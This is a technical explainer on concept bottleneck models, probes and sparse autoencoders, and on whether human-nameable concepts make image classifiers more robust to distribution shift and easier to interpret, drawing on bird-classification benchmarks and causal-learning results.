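# Whether transferable concepts would make AI systems more robust and more interpretable

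## What is a transferable concept?

In machine learning, a transferable concept is a property, such as "has red wings", that a model can recognise in data from several sources and that is relevant to the model's task in the same way in each. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match a set of example answers, but nobody specifies which properties of the input it should use. The network may therefore depend on properties that work in the training data and fail elsewhere, and a person who looks at the activations cannot easily tell which properties it is using. Some researchers hope to ease both problems by building models around concepts that people have words for, or by finding such concepts inside existing models.

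Much of this research uses photographs of birds. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The task is to name the species, which is the label. Annotators also marked each photograph for 312 visual attributes, with wing colour, for example, split into yes-or-no concepts such as "red wings" and "brown wings". In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) cut the list to 112 and used a majority vote to give all photographs of a species the same marks. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked "black wings", every crow photograph got that mark, even those in which the wings are out of view.

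### Concepts as functions

Formally, a concept is a function c that takes an input x and returns a number between 0 and 1. Kearns and Schapire (1994) studied this definition in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* and allowed two readings of the number: the probability that x counts as an example of the concept, or the degree to which x exemplifies it. They observed that almost everyone agrees on which objects are chairs, but people disagree about stools and benches. Similarly, the value of "red wings" is near 1 for a scarlet wing, near 0 for a black one, and in between for a rusty brown one. The training data contain only yes-or-no labels, and in the CUB bird dataset each photograph's labels come from a single crowd worker.

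The function c describes the photograph itself. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) emphasizes that a concept is a property of the example and has nothing to do with a model's prediction. A model has only an estimate of c, written ĉ, and much of the trouble with concept-based models comes from treating ĉ as if it were c. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead defines the concept "red" as a set of objects paired with the sentences that are true of all of them. The function definition is more convenient for experiments because an experimenter can compare ĉ(x) with c(x) for each photograph.

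### The two things that can transfer

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a language, a photographer's archive, or a style of drawing. (Kearns and Schapire instead use "domain" to mean the set of all possible inputs.) A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Inputs from a distribution other than the training distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

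A concept must meet two separate requirements to transfer, one of which is recognition. Kearns and Schapire call an estimate good if it is within a tolerance γ of the true value on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a particular distribution. An estimate of "red wings" can therefore be good for sunlit photographs but poor for watercolours. Recognition transfers when the same estimate ĉ still meets this standard in the new domain.

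The other is the concept's relation to the label, which transfers when the probability of each species, given the concepts, is the same in both domains. Suppose every bird with red wings and a short beak belongs to one species in one region, but to either of two species in another. A detector could identify red wings perfectly in both regions, but a model that learned to predict species from these concepts in the first region would still misidentify some birds in the second.

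In an early study, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) separated recognising attributes from relating them to animals. They wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training images. Their system recognised attributes and took the relation between attributes and animals from a published table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. Only attribute recognition therefore had to transfer to the new animals.

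*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways concepts can fail to transfer. The concept scores may change when they should not, the step from concepts to label may stop working when the mix of concepts changes, or the list of concepts may be incomplete. For example, if two species differ only in their song, no list of visual attributes will separate them in any domain.

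### How concepts get into a model

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred papers and distinguishes what concepts mean from how a model detects them in data. AI models differ in both respects.

The most direct way to give a model concepts is for people to name them and train the model to predict them. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) does this in two stages. In a model that identifies birds, the first stage, g, maps a photograph x to a list of concept scores c, and the second, f, maps those scores to a species y. The prediction is f(g(x)), so any information the model uses from the photograph must pass through the concept scores. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, f is a single linear layer, so each species has one weight for each concept, and a person can read these weights.

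Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages.

- Independent training fits g to the annotators' concept marks and, separately, fits f to predict species from those same marks. In use, however, f receives the output of g, errors included, and it has had no practice with errors.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g actually produces. This removes the mismatch.
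- Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising the species error plus λ times the concept error. As λ shrinks towards zero the result approaches an ordinary network with no interest in concepts, and as λ grows it approaches the sequential model. For the birds Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01.

The choice affects what the scores mean. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) rates independent training as the closest to human meaning, though less accurate. In joint training, g is also adjusted to improve the species prediction, so the "red wings" score can come to carry extra information about the species. Information leakage is information about the label that passes through the concept layer without belonging to the named concepts. Graded scores, called soft concepts, leave more room for it than hard concepts, which pass on only 0 or 1.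 Hard concepts don't guarantee that the scores keep their meaning either. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that under the majority-vote marks each species has a unique pattern of zeros and ones, so a model could identify the species by any means and then look up its pattern.

The bottleneck also permits a concept intervention, in which a person corrects a predicted concept and f recomputes the species. For CUB, Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of related concepts at a time, on the reasonable assumption that someone looking at a wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour.

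Annotation is expensive, and some newer concept bottleneck models do without it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a design in which a language model writes the list of concepts and a second model, trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each photograph fits each concept. The concepts still have names from the start, but no person has checked those names against the photographs.

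Alternatively, the model can find its own concepts. Training then rewards a general property of the representation, such as disentanglement, without specifying the concepts. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate tracks a single factor of variation, such as colour or position. People name the concepts afterwards, if they can. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) treat such bottlenecks separately in *CBM-Bench*, a suite of tests for concept models, because there is no list of correct concepts to score them against.

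Finally, researchers can read concepts out of a network that nobody designed around concepts. The simplest tool is a probe. To build one for red wings, a researcher runs hundreds or thousands of labelled photographs through a network trained only to name species, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the wings are red and low otherwise. The vector w gives a concept direction, a direction in the space of activations along which researchers can read the concept's presence and may be able to change it. However, Koh and colleagues note that a probe's accuracy does not show how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes, or whether the network uses the concept in its answer.

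A probe needs a name and labelled examples before it can start. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs neither. It is a small network with two layers that learns to take activations apart and put them back together:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of features z, and the function ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ, a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature, given by the columns of W₂. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of z. The penalty leaves only a few of the many features active for any one input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes this method for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features.

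A sparse autoencoder produces features, each of which is a number and a direction. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, reserves the word "concept" for a description in natural language. The distinction is useful because a person still has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and name it, and the name may fit only the inputs that person looked at.

### Kinds of distribution shift

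*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats each image as the product of a set of attributes, one of which is the label. In a shift, the mix of attributes changes but the way they produce an image stays the same. This definition covers several of the shifts that matter for birds.

Changed backgrounds are the best-known case. If every robin in the training photographs is against the sky, the sky predicts the label "robin" as well as the bird's plumage does. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset around this problem. They cut each bird out of its photograph, pasted it onto a type of scene assigned to its species, and reshuffled the assignments for the test. The older Waterbirds dataset has just two classes of bird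 and two backgrounds, land and water. In both datasets, the relation between plumage and species stays the same.

The proportions of groups can also change. A training set might consist mostly of adult males in breeding plumage, with a handful of drab females, while the two appear equally often in the data the model is later used on. In the extreme case, the training set has no females, which Wiles and colleagues treat as a separate kind of shift called unseen data.

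New combinations of known attributes are a harder test of recognition. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 synthetic images for a benchmark called *SUB*, each showing a known species with one attribute swapped, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. The training data contain Blue Jays and yellow crowns, but never together. On ordinary photographs, a model that detects crown color can't be told apart from one that identifies the species and fills in its usual attributes. On the altered Blue Jay, the first should give a high score to "yellow crown" and the second to "blue crown".

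Image corruption, such as noise, blur or coarse pixels, degrades a picture of a bird without changing the bird. Choi and colleagues call this a low-level shift. The concept scores should stay the same, so any change in them counts as a recognition failure. An adversarial perturbation also changes the picture, but someone has chosen the change to make the model err, and it may be too slight for a person to notice. Random noise exposes a model's weaknesses only by chance, whereas an attacker looks for them, so a model's success on noisy images is poor evidence that it can withstand an attack.

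In the wider literature, "concept shift" usually means a change in the relation between input and label, as in *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024). Choi and colleagues use the similar term "concept-level shift" differently, to mean a change in which concepts appear, as when land replaces water behind a bird.

### Three parts of interpretability

"Interpretable" covers at least three properties that researchers can measure separately.

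A model's named concept may not match the name's human meaning. A score for "red wings" should respond to the wings. One check in *CBM-Bench* takes a map of how much each pixel contributed to a concept score and computes the share of positive contributions inside the region an annotator outlined. Another check, purity, finds the model score that best matches each true concept and measures its lead over the runner-up. If two scores match "red wings" almost equally well, neither clearly represents that concept.

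An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drives the output. The usual threat to faithfulness is leakage, which Alshami and colleagues measure as any information about the species that the predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept carries. Saralajew and colleagues use a cruder test for models that keep hidden information alongside the scores. They try to reconstruct the model's predictions from the visible scores alone.

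A person may or may not be able to predict what the model will do, or correct it when it errs. Intervention experiments test correction with simulated people who always know the true concept, which is a generous assumption. Studies with real participants are harder to run. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used two species of sparrow and six concepts, and had to discard every photograph in which a relevant part of the bird was hidden, because the concept labels were assigned by species and would have included features that weren't visible.

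These properties depend on one another. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a "curved beak" score that actually tracks the look of the whole species. The second stage of the model learns to treat that score as evidence of species, and may use it quite faithfully. If a person then inspects the beak and corrects the score, they mean the new value to describe only the beak, but the model still uses it as a measure of the whole species' look.

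### The two claims

The robustness claim is that a model that relies on transferable concepts loses less accuracy under distribution shift than a comparable model that does not. This is partly true almost by definition. A model should lose little accuracy if it still recognizes the concepts in the new domain, the concepts still relate to the label in the same way, and the list of concepts is complete. Experiments have to settle whether the concepts that models actually acquire, by any of the routes above, meet those conditions, and under which shifts.

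The interpretability claim is that such a model is easier for people to understand, in one or more of the three senses.

The claims about robustness and interpretability could each be true without the other. A network might rely on features that work equally well in photographs, sketches and infrared images but correspond to no word in any language, which would make it robust but opaque. Conversely, a bottleneck model might include "water in the background" among its concepts. If the concept's score responds to water and the model uses that score as its weights indicate, anyone can see that it classifies a bird as a duck because there is a pond behind it. This model is easy to understand, but it will fail to recognize a duck in a car park.

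## Why might shared concepts survive a change in the data?

The robustness claim needs a reason to expect that detectors trained on concepts will work in new domains. Researchers first argued that they would by analogy with people.

People recognise bridges in a huge variety of settings, and they extend the concept to ant bridges, the bridge of a song and bridging the gender gap. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, attributed this to analogy. A person maps the essence of one situation onto another, so a river bridge's role in joining two sides carries over, rather than its appearance. Mitchell argued that AI systems were brittle at least partly because they lacked this ability, and that this brittleness included errors outside their training conditions and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Mitchell also judged that no AI system in 2021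 came close to humanlike abstraction. That judgment is out of date, but the argument that abstraction produces robustness doesn't depend on it.

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar contrast. People tend to form sparse abstractions that they can combine or carry over to new domains, while statistical learning produces patterns and probability distributions that can fail when the new domain is too far from the training data. The paper attributes this difference partly to the common sense about physics and behaviour that people start with, much of it causal. Models built on explicit knowledge also extend to new cases, in ways that people can inspect, but somebody has to formalise the theory and connect its terms to raw sensor data, and such models have not matched large language models. The paper therefore doesn't conclude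 that AI should simply switch to explicit concepts.

A third version of the argument is based on causation. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues used this example in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) to argue that statistical associations are reliable only while conditions stay fixed, and that a model of the mechanisms behind the data would show which associations to trust after a change.

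A score for "red wings" is much more limited than Mitchell's "bridge" because it cannot be extended to a new use. An argument about human abstraction therefore does not automatically apply to a list of 112 bird attributes. But four more specific mechanisms could make even these limited concepts robust.

### Sharing dilutes spurious links

Koh and colleagues proposed this mechanism to explain why their bottleneck models made fewer errors than a standard model when the backgrounds changed. Several species share each concept, so it appears against several backgrounds, and no single background predicts it well.

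Suppose a dataset has 200 bird species with equal numbers of photographs, and each species has its own type of background. All the cardinals, and no other species, appear against the sky. The correlation between "sky" and "cardinal" is then 1, the highest possible value.

Now suppose the model must predict not the species but "red wings", which cardinals share with 19 other species. Every bird against the sky still has red wings, but 19 out of 20 red-winged birds are somewhere else. If m of N species share an attribute, its correlation with the background of any one of them is

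√[(N − m) / (m(N − 1))]

With N = 200 and m = 20, this comes to about 0.21. If half the species share the attribute, it drops to 0.07. Wing colour predicts the concept far better than the sky does, so training should favour it.

This argument considers only one background at a time, but all the backgrounds together still determine every attribute. A network that can recognise the 20 backgrounds of the red-winged species can add up 20 yes-or-no signals, one per background, and the total has a correlation of 1 with "red wings". The shortcut still exists, though it is harder to learn because it requires 20 backgrounds instead of one.

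Dilution therefore works only if the network learns to use the red wings before it learns the list of 20 scenes. Neural networks tend to settle on simple features. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates oranges from avocados by colour alone. That bias usually counts as a fault, but here it would help, because a red patch is simpler than a list of scenes. It could do harm when the concept is subtle, such as a slight curve in the beak, and the backgrounds are vivid.

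The annotations can also favour the shortcut. A majority vote can label a photograph "red wings" even when the wings are out of view. The background is still visible, so the list of backgrounds fits these labels better than the wings do.

Finally, the figure of 0.21 depends on backgrounds being unrelated to attributes. This was true in Koh and colleagues' experiment, because they assigned the backgrounds at random, but in nature birds with webbed feet tend to live near water. If the 20 web-footed species all appeared on water and no others did, the correlation between water and webbed feet would be 1, and sharing the concept among 20 species would not reduce it. Koh and colleagues expected concepts to make a model more robust where accidental features of the training data predict the label better than they predict the concepts. They did not expect this benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts.

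### Known concepts can describe new classes

Ten yes-or-no concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A model that learns each class separately needs examples of every class, whereas ten concept detectors need only examples with and without each concept, and every photograph serves as an example for all ten. Once the detectors work, a person can use these concepts to describe a class that was absent from the training data. Lampert and colleagues relied on this when they recognised unseen kinds of animal from a published table of attributes. *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) gives a more modern example, in which somebody who has never seen a Tesla Model X could still classify one by recognising an SUV, a T logo, gull-wing doors and the absence of exhaust pipes.

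Somebody has to supply the description of a new species, however, because the second stage of a concept bottleneck model learns weights only for the species in its training data. The new species must also differ from the others in at least one listed concept.

The detectors must also work independently of one another, which is harder to guarantee. If yellow crowns and black wings always occur together in the training data, the labels don't show which of the two features "yellow crown" refers to. A "yellow crown" detector that responds to black wings will score perfectly until it is tested on a new species with only one of these features. With one fixed set of marks per species, 200 species can display at most 200 of the 1,024 combinations, so at least 824 are untested. The altered Blue Jays in the *SUB* benchmark test for this failure.

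Ilievski and colleagues report that logic-based systems combine known parts into new wholes by design, while statistical methods have struggled to do so. Deep learning has improved at this, typically when researchers add components that mirror the structure of the domain. But most of the evidence is experimental, and it is hard to predict when a given network will succeed. Earlier bottleneck models also had a mixed record. According to Koh and colleagues, ordinary neural networks soon overtook these models in accuracy, and the bottleneck models remained popular mainly for learning new classes from a handful of examples.

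### A smaller space is easier to learn in

A model that has to find its own features in raw data can go wrong in many more ways than one that only has to weigh 20 concepts. In linear regression, this can make a large difference.

Suppose each input is a list of 512 independent random numbers with the same variance, and the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of them, with no noise. The model has 100 training examples. A direct model must find 512 weights from 100 equations. Infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the usual method chooses the set with the smallest total size. This recovers the part of the true weights that lies in the 100 directions the examples cover and sets the rest to zero. On average, the model captures 100/512 of the signal, or about 20%, and misses the other 80%. (The signal here means the variance of the quantity to predict.)

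A concept model first reduces the 512 numbers to 20 concept scores, each a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, and then finds 20 weights. For this, 100 examples are more than enough. If the answer depends only on the concepts, the model recovers it exactly. If a share s of the signal lies outside the concepts, the model necessarily misses that share. It also misses a little more, because the missing part acts like noise when the model fits its 20 weights. For normally distributed inputs, the total is

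s × [1 + 20/(100 − 20 − 1)] ≈ 1.25 s

The concept model therefore does better if 1.25 s is less than 80%, or s is less than about 64%. The concepts could leave out more than half of what determines the answer and still be worth using.

The advantage disappears as data accumulate:

| Training examples | Signal the direct model misses | Signal the concept model misses | Concept model wins if s is below |
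|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 1.69 s | 53% |
| 100 | 80% | 1.25 s | 64% |
| 200 | 61% | 1.11 s | 55% |
| 400 | 22% | 1.05 s | 21% |
| 512 | 0% | 1.04 s | never |

With 512 examples, the direct model has as many equations as unknowns and makes no errors, but the concept model will always miss whatever its concepts leave out.

Koh and colleagues analysed a different case, in which the concepts are complete but both the concepts and the label are noisy. With d inputs, k concepts, concept noise of variance σ_C² and label noise of variance σ_Y², they compared how far each model's error exceeds the unavoidable minimum. As the data grow, the ratio of the concept model's excess error to the direct model's approaches

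[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

For 20 concepts and 512 inputs, this is about 4% if the concepts have no noise and 52% if they are as noisy as the label. Complete concepts therefore keep their advantage with any amount of data, as long as annotators can mark them accurately.

Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, that radiologists use directly to assign the grade. A bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well on this task as a standard model trained on all of it. On the bird task, the joint bottleneck model did only slightly better than the standard model, and only when data were scarce.

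Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar turned the idea into two theorems. The first compares the expected errors of a concept model and a direct model when the data does not shift. By this comparison, the best set of concepts is the smallest one that still covers the signal, and the penalty for anything left out grows with the number of examples. The regression above supports both conclusions, but the theorem's exact formula is unreliable. With 100 examples and a complete set of 20 concepts, the formula gives an error of about 65% where the true error is zero. The proof splits the inverse of a product of two matrices into separate inverses, which is not generally valid for matrices of these shapes.

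The second theorem connects the argument to changes in the data. It concerns confounders, which are outside factors linked to both the input and the label, such as the setting of a photograph. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar treat both concepts and confounders as directions in the space of activations. They conclude that the bias a confounder introduces is proportional to its overlap with the concept, and that a concept is free of bias only if its direction is at right angles to every confounder. For example, if taking a dog outdoors moves the activations only along the "outdoor" direction, a "floppy ears" score at right angles to that direction will not change. A direct model can use all the directions, including "outdoor".

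They also argue that human concepts are likely to meet this condition because people have seen things like dogs in many settings. That is a reason to trust the human concept c, but the model uses its own estimate ĉ, which it may have learned from much narrower data.

### Testing the smaller space

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their theory with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which represents both as lists of numbers that can be compared. They had the language model GPT-4 propose concepts and filtered out those that were uninformative or did not reduce the error. For each image, they scored each concept by how similar CLIP's representation of the image was to its representation of the concept's name. A linear model then predicted the image's class from these scores. The baseline was a linear model that predicted the class directly from CLIP's representation of the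 image.

The effect of data size was what the regression would suggest. Tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, compared sets of 20, 30 and 50 concepts, using between 40 and 10,000 training images. Smaller concept sets did better with few images and larger ones with many. On three further datasets, of birds, food and textures, the concept model beat the baseline when there were fewer than ten images per class, but the baseline overtook it as data increased.

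They tested distribution shift with MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context. In one test, a model had to tell cats from dogs after training on 1,700 images in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Exceptions made up between 0% and 13% of the training images. The concept model was more accurate than the baseline, and its lead was largest when exceptions were rarest. The researchers had checked by hand before training that no concept referred to the setting, but the concepts' average overlap with "indoor" and "outdoor" was still 0.80, about half their average overlap with one another (1.65). The condition in the second theorem therefore held only roughly.

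Another test put animals and vehicles in unfamiliar contexts, such as horses in barns after training on horses with trees or statues. The concept model scored higher in all 12 versions, usually by more than ten percentage points. These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because each set of test images contained only one of the two classes. A model that had merely become more likely to answer "horse" would also have scored well on a set of horse images.

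In a third test, the models were trained on 750 CIFAR-10 images and then classified images of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a different collection. The concept model reached 78.8% accuracy and the baseline 70.4%. There are no matching figures for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the result does not show whether the concept model lost less accuracy under the shift or was better from the start.

The model must also be able to detect the concepts. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that noise in one concept's score shrinks the weight on that concept and distorts the weights on all the others. A complete list that includes a few concepts CLIP recognises poorly could therefore do worse than a shorter one.

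### Causes change less than correlations

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the causal mechanism with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature in much the same way in Austria and Switzerland, although the two countries have different proportions of high-altitude stations.

Suppose that in two countries, 80% of high-altitude weather stations and 20% of low-altitude ones are cold. Half of the stations in the first country are at high altitude, but only a fifth of those in the second are. A model that predicts temperature from altitude can use the same rule in both countries. But a model that predicts altitude from temperature needs a different rule in each, because a cold station has an 80% chance of being at high altitude in the first country and only a 50% chance in the second. The physics is the same, but the rule for predicting cause from effect also depends on the share of stations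 at high altitude.

They generalise this into the principle that the process generating the data consists of separate mechanisms, and that a change to one does not alter the others. They also hypothesise that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If so, a model whose parts match the mechanisms will need changes to only a few of those parts. A new camera, for example, changes how red wings turn into pixels but not which species have red wings, so the developers of a bottleneck model could retrain the first stage and keep the second. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar recommend concepts partly because a better detector can replace an old one as long as the scores keep their meaning.

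Named concepts do not necessarily match the causal mechanisms, though. Koh and colleagues say that their concepts need not cause the label. Their example is swelling, which accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. A bottleneck model can use swelling to predict arthritis quite accurately until patients start taking a drug that reduces the swelling without treating the arthritis.

The causal argument doesn't fit bird classification, because the second stage of a bottleneck model predicts a cause, the species, from its effects, such as red wings. The proportion of each species that has red wings is stable, but the probability of a species given red wings depends on how common each species is. If two species share the same marks and one becomes rarer, a bird with those marks is more likely to belong to the other. This problem disappears if every species has a unique set of marks and the model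 detects them all correctly, but that again requires a complete list of concepts and reliable detectors.

Most work on causality starts with a list of variables such as altitude and temperature, but an image is a grid of pixels, so a system that learns from images has to discover the variables itself. Schölkopf and colleagues call the discovery of suitable variables a central problem for AI. The variables a system can find depend on the changes it observes. Forks and knives, for instance, usually appear together, and a system that never saw one without the other would have little reason to represent them separately.

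### Must a robust agent learn causes?

Schölkopf and colleagues argued that a causal model would help with new domains. Richens and Everitt (2024) went further in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proving that, for a particular class of problems, an agent that copes with enough different shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret is the difference between its expected score and the best possible one. A shift is an intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable or adding noise to it, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. The theorem is that if the agent's regret stays below a bound for all these shifts, an observer can reconstruct an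 approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. For small regret, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the bound, and at zero regret the reconstruction is exact.

A simple case shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet and scores one point for a correct bet. With the sprinkler on, the lawn is wet on 80% of days. An observer who doesn't know this figure keeps the lawn dry on some randomly chosen days by covering it, tells the agent what fraction of days are covered, and gradually increases that fraction. The best bet switches from "wet" to "dry" when the overall chance of a wet lawn falls to 50%, which happens when the lawn is uncovered on 62.5% of days. The observer can then calculate the unknown probability as 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%. The observer repeats the procedure with the sprinkler off, and if the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler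 affects the lawn. The full proof does this for every variable that influences the score, including ones the agent cannot see.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts. Together, the results strongly support a link between robustness and causal knowledge, but they provide much weaker support for human concepts.

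The proof takes the list of variables as given, and they can be anything that interacts causally, including properties that people have no words for. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy, its rule for choosing decisions, as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An observer can compute one from the other, but the theorem doesn't show that the causal model is inside the agent, whose activations need not contain a separate direction for "sprinkler".

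The theorem also applies only to agents that are already robust to a very large set of shifts: interventions on every variable in the environment. Most real systems are robust to far fewer shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect that one could learn only part of the causal structure from such systems. Their proof does not cover tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment that determines its score, although they expect the result to extend to these tasks.

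Most importantly for concept-based models, the theorem derives causal knowledge from robustness, so it gives no reason to think that teaching a model a list of concepts will make it robust. The converse result doesn't either, because it requires not only the variables but also the causal relations among them, and a bottleneck model learns only to detect concepts and predict a label from them. Training may also fail to produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that agents trained across many environments have an incentive to learn one, which is related to the view that broad data suffice without concept labels. But no incentive will help if the training data are compatible with several causal structures.

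They do conclude that people could extract an understandable causal model from any sufficiently robust system, which would help interpretability. In the lawn example, though, the extracted model is readable because the observer chose to vary the sprinkler and the cover, and already had words for both. It would be readable whatever form the agent's own representation took.

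## Do models that decide through named concepts cope better with new data?

Concept bottleneck models have coped better than ordinary networks with some shifts and worse with others. Their best-known success concerns birds on unfamiliar backgrounds.

### New backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on TravelingBirds, their dataset of birds with reshuffled backgrounds. A standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each misidentified 48.2% and the sequential model 49.6%. On ordinary bird photographs, the standard network misidentified 17.5%, and the bottleneck models between 19.9% and 24.3%. The bottleneck models were therefore somewhat less accurate on familiar data but much more accurate after the shift, as the robustness claim predicts.

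The concept-based models still got almost half the birds wrong. Their concept detectors misjudged about eight of the 112 concepts per bird, compared with about four on ordinary photographs. Cutting out the birds and pasting them onto other backgrounds may explain some of these mistakes. The rest occurred because each concept was still linked to the background, although sharing it among several species had weakened that link. Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment.

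It is also unclear whether the bottleneck itself helped. Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict the concepts as a side task, but it did not have to use them to choose the species. This network had the lowest error of all on ordinary photographs, 16.2%, but they left it out of the background test. Learning about wings and beaks might be enough to make a network rely less on the background, even if it does not base its decision on those concepts.

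Choi and colleagues got the opposite result with a newer kind of concept model. They fitted a concept layer to a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data. Under concept-level shifts, such as a bird's background changing from water to land, this model lost more accuracy than two classifiers that worked directly on the foundation model's output, and it ended up less accurate than both.

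The choice of concepts could explain part of the disagreement, since Koh and colleagues did not expect "an arbitrary set of concepts" to help. All 112 of their concepts describe the bird, whereas Choi and colleagues' examples of concepts include "grass" and "beach" as well as "stripes". If a list includes "beach", the second stage can still rely on the background by treating a beach as evidence for a seabird.

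### Noise, blur and fog

Image corruption is a simpler test because it doesn't change the bird, the background or the right answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of corruption, including noise, fog, motion blur and dead pixels, at five levels of severity. They used the CUB bird images and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They built every model from clean images and then froze it.

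All the models used the 512 numbers CLIP uses to represent an image. Of the three concept models, DCBM gets its concepts by clustering pieces cut from the training images, while label-free and post-hoc CBMs measure how well CLIP's output matches the names of concepts. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the same numbers without using concepts. They also tried zero-shot CLIP, which compares each image with the names of the classes and needs no further training.

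The table gives each model's accuracy on clean images, its average accuracy at the middle severity level, and the share of its clean accuracy that it kept at that level.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Kept | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 65% | 75.8% | 35.1% | 46% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 70% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 53% |
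| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 69% | 77.7% | 50.8% | 65% |
| Linear classifier | 79.7% | 56.7% | 71% | 81.4% | 59.1% | 73% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 74% | 55.4% | 41.0% | 74% |

The linear classifier was more accurate than every concept model on both clean and corrupted images. It also kept more of its accuracy when images were corrupted, slightly more on ImageNet and much more on birds. Because all the models received the same 512 numbers, this is strong evidence against the claim that concepts make models more robust to this kind of shift.

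A little algebra makes the result less surprising. Choi and colleagues write a concept model of this type as

f(x) = W C φ(x) + b

Here φ(x) is the foundation model's output, each row of C is a concept direction, and W holds the weights from concepts to classes. W times C is also a matrix of weights, so the whole model is a linear classifier in a restricted form. The restriction matters only if there are fewer concepts than numbers in φ(x). The label-free and post-hoc models each had 4,589 concepts on ImageNet. If those concepts point in enough different directions, the models can reproduce any linear classifier on 512 numbers, so the concept bottleneck doesn't restrict them. On birds, the post-hoc model had only 112 concepts and was the most robust of the three. That fits the idea that a narrow bottleneck helps, but the models also differed in other ways, and the linear classifier still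 beat the post-hoc model.

Corruption also disrupted the explanations. At the highest severity, the top-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images, depending on the model, and in 89% to 100% of bird images. On ImageNet, fewer than two of the original top five concepts remained in the top five on average. The top-five result is stronger evidence of disruption, because a change in the top concept alone could be trivial when thousands of concepts have close scores.

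Part of the cause is the way the models scale their scores. DCBM's scores barely vary from one image to another, so the model divides each score by its usual spread to make the differences usable. In one photograph of a cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the leading concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The usual spread was about 0.00003, so the scaled score dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model's answer changed to "American egret". A person would still see a tidy list of concepts beside that answer, with no sign that the image was damaged.

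### New combinations of familiar attributes

Bader and colleagues built the *SUB* benchmark, with its altered Blue Jays, to catch models that infer a bird's attributes from its species. They made the images with a text-to-image model, but it tended to produce an ordinary Blue Jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. They therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of the altered Blue Jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. They averaged the model's outputs for the two images wherever those outputs were similar, gradually let the images diverge, and kept only the altered Blue Jay.

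They generated 500 images for each combination of species and attribute. A separate vision model checked whether the new attribute was present, and they kept the 50 images with the highest confidence scores. People then removed unreliable combinations, which left 768. In a final test, volunteers identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time.

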